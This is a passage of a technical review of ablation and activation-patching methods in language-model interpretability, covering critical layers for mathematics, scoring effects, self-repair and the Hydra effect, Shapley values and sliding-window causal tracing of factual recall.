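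The same layers were critical in all four variants, at all five difficulty levels of the MATH problems and in all seven subject categories. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training determines which layers mathematics depends on, and that later training does not change this. The second claim has good support, since the variants come from quite different training methods. The first is a little loose, because the experiments show that the pattern exists by the end of pre-training, but not when or why it forms.

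The team also removed the attention and MLP blocks of each layer separately in the instruction-tuned models. At Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both blocks contributed to the drop in performance. At Llama's layer 18, removing the attention block did almost nothing, while removing the MLP block did nearly as much damage as removing the whole layer, so that layer's importance comes mostly from its MLP block.

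To explain why these layers matter, Nepal and colleagues measured how the models group tokens. They sorted the token vectors after the first layer into 50 clusters, did the same after every later layer, and compared the groupings using normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. On mathematics, the score fell sharply around layers 20–25 of Qwen and 13–18 of Llama, which include the critical layers. On trivia, it hardly changed. Nepal and colleagues conjecture that the critical layers relate different types of token, such as numbers and operators.

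They call this analysis exploratory, and it deserves little weight because it uses only one long prompt for each task, and the mathematics prompt contains a wider variety of tokens. A large change in the representation may also be unimportant. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) shows that cosine similarity, another common measure of representational change, poorly predicts the damage from removing a layer.

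### One benchmark scored in three ways

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found that scoring the same questions in different ways can produce a contrast similar to the one between mathematics and trivia, which looks like a contrast between reasoning and recall. They removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. They used three scoring methods. The first compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. The second scores the probability of the answer as a continuation of the prompt, token by token. In the third, the model writes freely until it reaches a final answer.

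Under both likelihood methods, only the earliest layers looked important. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also substantially reduced performance. The questions and the removed layers were the same, so the difference must come from what each method requires of the model.

Suppose, for example, that the intact model gives the correct option, B, a probability of 90%. After an ablation, B has 10%, the other three options have 3% each, and the remaining 81% goes to an irrelevant word. Likelihood scoring still marks the answer correct, because B is more probable than A, C or D. A model writing its own answer will probably produce the irrelevant word, and may not recover.

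Song and colleagues take the losses under generation as evidence that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency need the network's full depth. Likelihood scoring does seem to understate the damage. But generation also requires the model to keep to a format, stop at the right time and avoid repeating itself, and the MMLU comparison doesn't show which of these requirements depend on the deeper layers.

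The same paper tests mathematics with both kinds of scoring. On MathQA, which is multiple-choice, removing a single layer never lowered the ordinary accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by more than about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On GSM8K, where the model had to write out a solution, the most damaging removals lowered accuracy by about 0.6. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and a multiple-choice score has less room to fall before it reaches chance. Still, a researcher who had run only MathQA would have had little reason to conclude that mathematics depends on a few critical layers.

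Song and colleagues also removed layers from Qwen3-8B, which lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by more than 0.5 in the worst cases. Layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most damaging to remove. (The number 23 probably recurs by coincidence, since Qwen3-8B is a different model with 36 layers.) They then removed the 32 attention heads of layer 35 one at a time. Removing certain heads lowered accuracy by about 0.6 each, while removing most of the others lowered it little or not at all. Groups of heads in this model share the same keys and values, and removing heads from the same group had similar effects. Song and colleagues call the heads that were damaging to remove "reasoning heads".

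The name may be too strong. A head in layer 35 can gather information from earlier tokens, but layer 35 is the last layer, so no later layer can use what the head writes, and heads at later positions read the stream as it was before layer 35. The head's output can therefore influence only the choice of the next token. The head might be copying an intermediate result into the text at the right moment, which would matter a great deal for the answer, or it might equally be keeping the output well formed. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

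The two papers also draw different conclusions about distillation, though their layer-removal results conflict less than those conclusions do. Nepal and colleagues find the same critical layers before and after distillation, while Song and colleagues write that it redistributes reasoning across depth. But when Song and colleagues removed layers, both Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version were vulnerable in the early and middle layers, and the distilled model was only slightly more robust in the deeper ones. Much of their evidence for redistribution comes from a different experiment, in which they transplanted attention output matrices between the two models. Putting one base matrix into the distilled model lowered its score by up to 0.06. That experiment measures where distillation made useful changes, and a layer can stay equally important while its weights improve.

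### Small errors in long answers

Skipping a layer can lower accuracy more on mathematics than on trivia, even if the layer does nothing specific to mathematics, because mathematical solutions are longer. A trivia answer may be a few words long, while a solution to a word problem can run to a hundred tokens or more. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Suppose that skipping a layer gives every token an independent 1% chance of being a mistake that makes the final answer wrong. A five-token answer is then correct with probability 0.99⁵, or 95%, and a 150-token solution with probability 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%. Accuracy falls by 5% on trivia and by 78% on mathematics.

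Compounding could also explain why only a few layers stand out. If skipping a neighbouring layer causes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of tokens, a 150-token solution will still have no fatal mistakes 86% of the time. A difference of less than one percentage point in the error rate per token is therefore enough to make one layer look critical and the next nearly harmless.

This account predicts that more layers become critical as answers get longer. With a 0.1% chance of error per token, a 4,000-token solution would be error-free only 2% of the time. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found something like this in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. They removed single layers from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and almost every layer mattered on AIME24, a set of competition problems that call for thousands of tokens of reasoning. But AIME24 is also much harder than GSM8K,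 and harder problems may need more of the network. The results for individual layers are also noisy because AIME24 has only 30 problems.

Differences in response length seem unlikely to explain the whole contrast between mathematics and trivia. Nepal and colleagues told the Qwen base model to answer trivia questions concisely, but they asked the base and reinforcement-trained Llama models to think step by step, and their prompt for the distilled models also called for reasoning before the answer. Even in the models prompted to reason, no layer became critical for trivia. However, the scoring was more lenient on trivia. A rambling trivia response could still pass if the right name appeared anywhere in it, whereas a mathematics response had to yield the right final answer.

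In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers removed single layers from the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and from a Mistral model, and added two tasks, writing code and summarising news articles. Performance on code dropped sharply when particular layers were removed, as it had on mathematics. Performance on summaries stayed largely stable, even though they also take many tokens to write. This again suggests that length isn't the sole cause of the drops, but a summary can still be good with a few wrong words, unlike a calculation.

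### Arithmetic without a long answer

The cleanest way to rule out compounding errors is to ask for a single token. Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", all with one-digit answers, and checked whether the correct digit was the most likely next token. In Llama, removing layers near the middle substantially reduced both accuracy and the probability of the correct digit. The task required no chain of reasoning and almost no formatting, so these layers evidently contribute to arithmetic itself, or to something that arithmetic needs.

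The sample answers that Nepal and colleagues print fit this finding. One problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The Qwen base model without layer 23 correctly works out 0.4 pages per minute and sets out to divide 120 by 0.4, but it gets 2,400 minutes instead of 300. It then converts 2,400 minutes to 30 hours instead of 40. Llama without layer 15 divides 20 by 8 and gets 4, and later divides 480 by 60 and gets 96. Both answers are fluent and follow a sensible plan. Two examples prove little, but if they are typical, "mathematical reasoning" is too broad a name for what these layers support.

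Shrestha and colleagues also directly compared one-token answers with generated ones, but only after removing seven layers of Qwen together. Removing layers together can do more damage than expected from the single removals.

| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct digit as next token | Correct answer when generating freely |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| Seven layers removed, then fine-tuned | 74% | 59% |

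The intact model scores 16 points lower with free generation, and the damaged model scores 15 points lower. Removing the layer therefore lowers scores about equally in the two formats, and compounding errors add almost nothing to the damage on these problems. The problems are very short, so this may not hold for a full GSM8K solution.

For full solutions, the team sampled 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact model and 100 from the fine-tuned model with seven layers missing, and had a language model sort the errors. Logic errors made up 67 of the intact model's wrong answers and 66 of the damaged model's, while purely arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23. The paper stresses the growing share of arithmetic errors, but samples of equal size don't show how many more mistakes the damaged model makes. The intact model gets about 11% of GSM8K problems wrong and the damaged one about 71%. Logic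 errors therefore rose from about 7% of all problems to about 47%, and purely arithmetic errors from about 1.5% to 16%. Most of the new errors are in logic, so lost arithmetic is only part of the damage in this model, although it might still be most of the damage when a single critical layer is missing.

### Broken formats and loops

A correct solution can also be marked wrong because the scoring program can't find the answer or the model never stops writing. In the same audit, correct answers that were badly formatted or not extracted accounted for only about 2 of the 60 points the damaged model lost. Fine-tuning may have repaired the model's formatting before the test, so this result may not hold for a model tested straight after an ablation.

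Shrestha and colleagues measured repetition in the model's output after removing single layers. In Qwen and Llama, the output stayed mostly free of repetition near the layers whose removal sharply reduced accuracy on mathematics and code. An exception was Qwen's layer 2, where repetition rose as accuracy fell. Removing layer 24 in Mistral caused a burst of repetition but no loss of accuracy, because the repetition came after a valid answer. Repetition and wrong answers can therefore occur separately.

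Loops are a more serious problem in long reasoning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. Removing one layer from s1.1-7B with a standard pruning method raised the share of looping responses from 30% to 83%. They used a language model to judge the answers, so that an unusual format would not count as an error. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the loops but did not restore the original accuracy, so the loops can't have been the only problem.

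In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed attention heads from small Qwen models in two orders and tracked how often answers kept the required format. When Mishra ranked heads by their effect on the reasoning tokens, more than 97% of answers kept the format even after enough removals to roughly halve GSM8K accuracy. With a ranking based on the final-answer tokens, the same number of removals brought accuracy close to chance, and only 56–64% of answers kept the format. A large fall in accuracy can therefore occur with or without a collapse in format, and accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

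Mishra's preliminary test on a distilled 7B model bears on Song and colleagues' reasoning heads. Removing a single head cut GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%, a larger drop than Song and colleagues found. But Mishra also removed three randomly chosen early heads, and one of them lowered accuracy by 45 points by itself. Mishra drew no conclusion, partly because the test did not distinguish lost reasoning from broken formatting. Song and colleagues compared all 32 heads of layer 35, so they can show that a few are unusual within that layer. They report only accuracy for those tests, so the heads' function remains unclear.

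### Controls still missing

A useful control would be to give the ablated model a correct solution and measure its loss on each token. Every prediction would then follow correct text, so errors couldn't accumulate. If the loss rose mainly on the results of calculations, the layer would probably contribute to arithmetic. If it rose mainly on words such as "so" and "therefore", the layer might help to choose the next step. A small rise on every token would favour the explanation that small errors compound when the model writes its own solution. Mishra measured the average loss on reasoning tokens, but in models with heads removed rather than layers, and an average can't show where the loss rose.

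Another limitation is that Nepal and colleagues used only zero ablation. Replacing layer 23's output with its average over many mathematics problems would keep what the layer adds on every input and remove only what is specific to each problem. If accuracy recovered, it would seem much less likely that the model works out particular answers in that layer.

Patching could test this more narrowly. An experimenter could run the model on Joy's problem and on an otherwise identical version in which she has to read 240 pages, then copy layer 23's output from the second run into the first just before the model writes the number of minutes. If the model now writes 600 instead of 300, the layer's output carries information about the result, or at least about the number of pages. If it still writes 300, that information probably reaches the answer by another route, and the damage from skipping the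 layer needs a different explanation.

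## Redundancy and compensation: when removing one part shows too little

Suppose a model contains two attention heads, A and B, and either is enough to produce the right answer, like the inputs of an OR gate. The intact model scores 1. Removing either head alone leaves the score at 1, so both look unimportant, but removing both lowers it to 0. The effect is super-additive, meaning that the drop from removing both heads together (1) is larger than the sum of the drops from removing each alone (0).

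The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides credit for a model's score among its parts. To compute it, we remove every part, restore the parts one at a time in some order, and record how much each adds to the score. A part's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders. Suppose a model scores 1 with head A, head B or both, and 0 with neither. Whichever head returns first adds 1, and the other adds 0. Averaged over the two possible orders, each head has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = ½, and the two values sum to the intact model's score.

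A value of ½ doesn't show whether the answer requires both heads or just one. Each head would also have a value of ½ if both were required, because whichever was restored second would add 1. But removing either head alone would then lower the score by 1 instead of leaving it unchanged.

### The Hydra effect

In this example, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. In a real model, B may read the residual stream that A writes to, so ablating A may change B's output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found such changes by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit while every other layer's output stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute.

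One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse for most prompts and layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. To see where the difference came from, they added up the changes in the later layers:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

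Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the answer's logit. A later attention layer adds 0.3, and a later MLP block subtracts 1.0. After we ablate the first layer, the later attention layer adds 1.0 and the MLP block subtracts only 0.3. Each change raises the logit by 0.7, which compensates for 1.4 of the 2.0 removed, so the logit falls by only 0.6.

McGrath and colleagues made this calculation for every layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced a layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements to average out the noise. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth. (The paper also reports a figure of 92% for layer 23, but this is how much of the variation in compensation the direct effect explained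 across prompts, not how much of the loss the model recovered.)

The Hydra effect is named after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when it lost one. After an ablation, some later attention layers contributed more, as the name suggests, but the MLP blocks compensated by lowering the answer's logit less than before. At layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLP blocks.

Wang and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused it, since dropout trains a model to work with parts missing. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

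### Self-repair after removing one head

Ablating a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary training text. They resampled each head's output and calculated

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

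If a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest, but the repair was rarely complete.

Some of it came from heads in the last layer of Pythia models. The attention and MLP blocks of a Pythia layer run in parallel, so no other component comes after these heads and could respond to their absence. The repair had to come from layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a number *S* proportional to the stream's length before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers *S* to a new value *S*′ and enlarges everything that remains:

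change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling has offset more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has compensated for its removal.

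Zero ablation is especially prone to this problem. For one head in Pythia-160M, *S* shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. The problem is smaller if researchers measure a logit difference, because rescaling multiplies the difference by the same factor. If two tokens' logits differ by 3, a 2% rescaling adds only 0.06 to the difference.

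On average, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also describe 30% as normalisation's share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model recovered 70% of a head's direct effect and normalisation supplied 30 of those 70 percentage points, its share of the repair would be 43%. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to deal with extreme cases.

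Later heads and MLP neurons accounted for the rest of the compensation. In tests on one head of Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP block often made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The largest contributors varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

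The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens for the same head, from almost none to more than the head had contributed. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted how ablating them would change the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

They were less worried about how repair affects the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and an important head will still stand out if its measured effect falls by half. That is reasonable for the largest effects, but a head near the cut-off could easily be misclassified. Where repair is nearly complete, even a very important head could be missed.

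### Opposition that was already there

Much of what the formula counts as self-repair may not be a response to damage. Suppose head P adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads P's output subtracts 0.7. Without P, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. But P's net contribution to the logit in the intact model was only 0.3, so the ablation effect is correct and P's direct effect overstates its importance.

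Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair generally. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied these neurons' activations gradually and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict at each step. The contribution of a backup that switches on when a neuron fails should stay the same until the neuron's signal drops below some level, whereas that of a standing counterweight should change in proportion to the signal.

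The researchers found that later components mostly changed in proportion to the main neurons. Of the 81 later components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these changed in the opposite direction to the main neurons. Lines fitted to three activation levels predicted the results at two held-out levels, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure. However, this experiment measured a difference between logits, and swapping one natural activation for another does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

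The experiment is good evidence that these components don't switch on suddenly. It can't rule out other backups, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth, and they tested only this task and IOI. The name "counterweight" is also slightly misleading, because a component that already helps the answer, and helps more as the main signal weakens, has the same kind of slope as one that starts out opposing it.

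Their framework suggests why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Measured from the midpoint of 3, its signal is +1 on the true statement and −1 on the false one. Setting the neuron to zero makes the signal −3 on both, which reverses and triples it on the true statement but triples it in the correct direction on the false one. The same ablation can therefore make a counterweight respond in opposite directions. With resampling, the size of the change also depends on the replacement prompt.

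Whole layers often oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Scaling a layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. Skipping a layer in these models therefore also removes part of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so corrections between adjacent layers can't fully explain self-repair.

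### Scoring a part across many subsets

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. A filter looks for one pattern at every position in an image or in an earlier layer's output. For a performance measure V and a set N of parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

φᵢ = (1/|N|) × sum over every subset S without *i* of [V(S with *i*) − V(S)] / C(|N| − 1, |S|)

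where C(|N| − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size that leave out *i*. This is the same average over orders as in the two-head example. It is also the only way of dividing up the full model's performance that gives nothing to parts that never change the score, gives equal shares to interchangeable parts, and lets researchers add up values computed on separate tests.

An exact calculation would require 2¹⁷²¹⁶ ablated networks, so Ghorbani and Zou used sampling to estimate the result. They put the filters in a random order and removed them one after another, replacing each filter's output with its mean. After each removal, they measured accuracy on 128 images and credited the removed filter with any drop. They repeated the process with new orders and averaged each filter's credits.

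The study used two shortcuts to reduce the computation. Inception-v3 stops working once about 10% of its filters are missing, so the study stopped removing filters in each order when accuracy fell below a threshold, and gave the remaining filters no credit. It also estimated a range of plausible values for each filter and kept sampling only the filters whose range included the cut-off for the top 100.

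The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, but the 3,000 orders they describe, with roughly 1,500 removals each, would require 4.5 million.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters changed nothing, but random selection is a weak baseline, partly because many of the top filters were in early layers and the random ones were not restricted to those layers. The comparison with single ablation is more relevant. In tests on four image classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class damaged its recognition more than removing those that ranked highest when ablated alone. Ablating filters one at a time evidently misses information about how they interact.

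Shapley values can still be low for redundant parts when a network is this fragile. Suppose it fails completely once 10% of its filters are removed, in random order. A filter with no substitute gets credit if it is among the first 10% removed, which happens one time in ten. If two filters can replace each other, only the second one removed gets credit, and only if both are among the first 10%. That happens about one time in 100, so each filter gets credit about one time in 200. If the losses are equal in size, each redundant filter has about one-twentieth of the value of the irreplaceable one. The even split between heads A and B depended on the model having no other parts whose loss could break it first.

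Newer studies also ablate many heads at once. *ProxySPEX*, a 2025 method for finding interactions, removes subsets of 96 heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tests the model on history questions to estimate the heads' separate contributions and their interactions. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes 75% of the heads at a time. Scores from removing more than half the heads identified smaller sets of heads that preserved the model's behaviour equally well.

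### Requiring every subset to be removable

Removing many parts together can also hide their importance. Suppose part C adds 3 to a logit and part D subtracts 3. Removing either one shifts the logit by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged. If C and D are both outside a proposed circuit, an experimenter who removes everything outside the circuit at once will see no change and may conclude that C and D are irrelevant.

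In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter criterion, under which a set of parts is unimportant on some input only if every subset of it can be removed without changing the output. C and D fail this test because removing either one alone changes the output, so both count as important. Removing the whole set tests only one altered model, in which errors may happen to cancel. If the parts play no role, the output shouldn't depend on which of them remain.

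The criterion is less decisive about A and B, because either is enough to produce the answer. They can't both be unimportant, since removing both destroys the answer, but either one alone can be. Bushnaq and colleagues also look for the fewest important parts, which favours keeping only one of the two. Their criterion therefore prevents redundancy from hiding a whole mechanism, but the explanation may omit some redundant copies.

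They used the criterion to break the weight matrices of a small language model into about 10,000 active pieces, each the product of two vectors. There are too many subsets of these pieces to test, so they tried random combinations, including partial removals, and used gradient ascent to search for combinations that did the most damage.

The two tests gave very different results for how the model closes the bracket in "< u , v". Under a lenient test that applied a single fixed set of removals, 14 pieces were enough to predict ">". Those same pieces failed completely when the removals from the rest of the model were chosen to be the most damaging combination. The lenient test was also misleading about a larger circuit. Under that test, the probability of ">" stayed near 1 after the circuit's pieces of the second attention layer were removed, but removing the same pieces from the real model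 cut it from 0.547 to 0.015.

Bushnaq and colleagues found no decomposition that fully satisfied the criterion. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations and 25 after 160 steps. They doubt that complete robustness is desirable. For example, if 1,000 parts each shift a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down, removing all of them changes nothing and removing any one has a negligible effect, but removing only those that push upwards lowers the logit by 5. A strict reading of the criterion would make at least some of these tiny effects important, so researchers need to decide how hard to search for damaging combinations.

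### Was the second head already working?

Neither Shapley values nor the every-subset criterion can show whether B contributed to the answer before the ablation. Suppose B contributes only when A is missing. The scores with both heads, either head alone, and neither head are the same as before, so each head still has a Shapley value of ½, even though only A contributes in the intact model.

To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can remove A while holding B's output at its value from the intact run. If B was already supplying the answer, the score stays at 1. If B supplies it only when A is missing, holding B's output fixed keeps it from compensating, and the score falls to 0.

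Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran this test on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads help to write the correct name, and Wang and colleagues had identified eight backups for them. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution, already 0.57 in the intact model, rose to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This further drop was only about half of the increase in the backups' contribution, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

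The response also grew gradually as the researchers removed more of the name movers. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' results on the same task, where seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, and all seven changed in the direction that offset the lost signal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a 2026 study of repair, finds both kinds of change in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information in turn, backup heads contributed more and heads that suppress the predicted token became less active.

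A completely silent backup is hard to find because, as Gong and colleagues prove, it can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Across 12 further tests in GPT-2 small, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head performed.

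If two heads, A and B, both supply the answer, ablating either one alone can have no effect. That result correctly measures what the model loses without that head, but it understates how much the head contributes to the answer. Ablating both heads together, or a window of adjacent layers, can reveal their shared contribution. If B instead responds only when A is missing, ablating A has a small effect that understates A's normal role, while ablating B has no effect because B normally contributes nothing. B still matters to anyone who wants to disable the behaviour, because removing A alone won't do it.

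## Sliding windows: locating factual recall in groups of adjacent layers

A researcher can find what adjacent layers contribute together by treating a group of them as a single component, measuring its effect, then shifting the group along the network and repeating. Researchers often interpret the resulting curve as showing where in the network a computation happens. The best-known examples concern factual recall, such as completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

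### How the window moves

A window has a width *w*, the number of layers it covers, and a stride, the number of layers it moves between measurements. At stride 1, a network with *L* layers has *L* − *w* + 1 full windows, so a 48-layer network has 44 windows of width 5. Researchers usually plot each window's effect at its centre layer, so the effect of layers 18–22 appears at layer 20.

Apart from the four layers at each end, every layer lies in five of these windows, and neighbouring windows share four of their five layers. If the layers' effects add up and vary independently by similar amounts, the effects of neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.8. A single layer can therefore produce a smooth hump several points wide. Only nine windows of this width fit without overlapping in 48 layers, so the 44 points provide much less evidence than 44 independent measurements would.

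The peak can even fall on a layer whose removal alone has no effect. Suppose that removing layer 18 or layer 22 reduces performance by 0.5, no other layer matters, and the effects add up. With five-layer windows, those centred on layers 16–19 contain only layer 18, and those centred on layers 21–24 contain only layer 22, so removing any one of these windows reduces performance by 0.5. The window centred on layer 20 contains both layers, so removing it reduces performance by 1, and the curve peaks there.

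At the ends of the network, a researcher can either stop at the last full window or clip the window so that it covers fewer layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) show in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that clipping can move a peak. They looked for the layer where the effect was largest for each of several hundred facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer language model. With a window width of 10, many peaks clustered at layer 5, the first position where the window isn't clipped. With narrower windows, this cluster moved towards layer 1, and a similar cluster near the top of the network moved from layer 24 towards layer 28.

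### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching that they called causal tracing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements that the model could complete correctly. Each statement takes the usual three runs:

- In the clean run, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
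- In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves. The average probability fell to 8.5%.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy selected clean activations back in at one token position.

The measured effect is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run. Full recovery would be an effect of about 18.6 percentage points.

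Copying back the whole residual stream at a single layer had a large effect, recovering 8.7 points at the last subject token for the best layer, layer 15. Copying back the output of a single MLP block generally had a negligible effect. These results are compatible because the stream at layer 15 contains the sum of everything earlier layers have added at that position, and one MLP block's output is only one term in that sum.

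Meng and colleagues took this to mean that the decisive information builds up over several layers. They switched to restoring ten adjacent MLP outputs at a time, from four layers before the plotted layer to five layers after it. The effect now peaked at 6.6 points, at layer 17 and the last subject token. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject as the model processes the end of its name. But the value plotted at layer 17 is the joint effect of restoring layers 13–22, so it doesn't show that layer 17 matters more than the other nine.

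The average also obscures variation between statements. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last one. Choosing the best window and position separately for each statement raised the average probability to 23.6%, recovering 82% of what the noise removed, compared with 35% for the best fixed window and position. Some of this gap must reflect real differences between facts, but taking the highest of several hundred values for each statement would raise the average even without them.

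MLP blocks may not play the same role in factual recall in all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP blocks at the last subject token.

### Joint patching against the sum of single layers

A window of ten layers should have a larger effect than one layer even if the layers act independently. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether a window's effect is larger than the sum of its layers' separate effects. They restored each MLP output in GPT-2 XL by itself at the last subject token, then added up the effects of adjacent layers. For a width of 5, for example, they compared the effect of the window centred on layer 4 with the sum of the separate effects of layers 2–6. If the effects were additive, the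 window effects would equal the sums.

They were not. The table compares the two curves' peaks in the middle layers, using Gaussian noise and probability as in the original study. The last column is calculated from the ratio.

| Width | Joint peak divided by summed peak | Share of joint peak beyond the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 43% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 37% |

We would expect more than half of each joint peak from adding up the small effects of restoring each layer alone. The rest depends on restoring the layers together. The single-layer curve had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

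Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations for this super-additive effect. When a researcher restores one MLP output, the neighbouring blocks still receive noisy input and keep adding corrupted outputs to the residual stream. Restoring the whole window stops all of them. Alternatively, the layers may together carry out an important step that none of them can perform alone, such as greatly increasing the right answer's logit.

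Later layers might also partly cancel what a single restored layer adds, an effect also seen in studies of self-repair. Suppose restoring layer A's output adds 1.0 to a logit but causes layer B to subtract 0.4, for a net effect of 0.6. Suppose restoring B's clean output alone also adds 0.6. The separate effects sum to 1.2. If both are restored, A adds 1.0 and B, now fixed at its clean output, adds 0.6, for a joint effect of 1.6, a third more than the sum. An experimenter could check for this by restoring A while holding B at its output from the corrupted run. In the example, A's separate effect would rise to 1.0 and the excess would disappear. If some excess remained, it would need another explanation.

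Part of the excess may come from the metric. Suppose the noise leaves the right answer with a probability of 8%, and restoring any one of five layers multiplies that answer's odds by 1.35, whatever the other layers do. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 10.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, so the five separate gains sum to about 12.5 points. Restoring all five together raises it to 28%, a gain of 20 points. The joint gain is 1.6 times the sum, even though the layers don't interact. This can't be the whole explanation, because the metrics Zhang and Nanda tried included logit difference, and they typically found joint peaks at least 20% higher than the sums across all their metrics, window widths and corruption methods. But it makes the three ratios in the table a poor measure of how strongly the layers interact.

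They advise researchers to patch single layers first and to use windows only when single layers seem to have small effects. Patching a window still measures only the combined effect of its layers.

### Noise or another name

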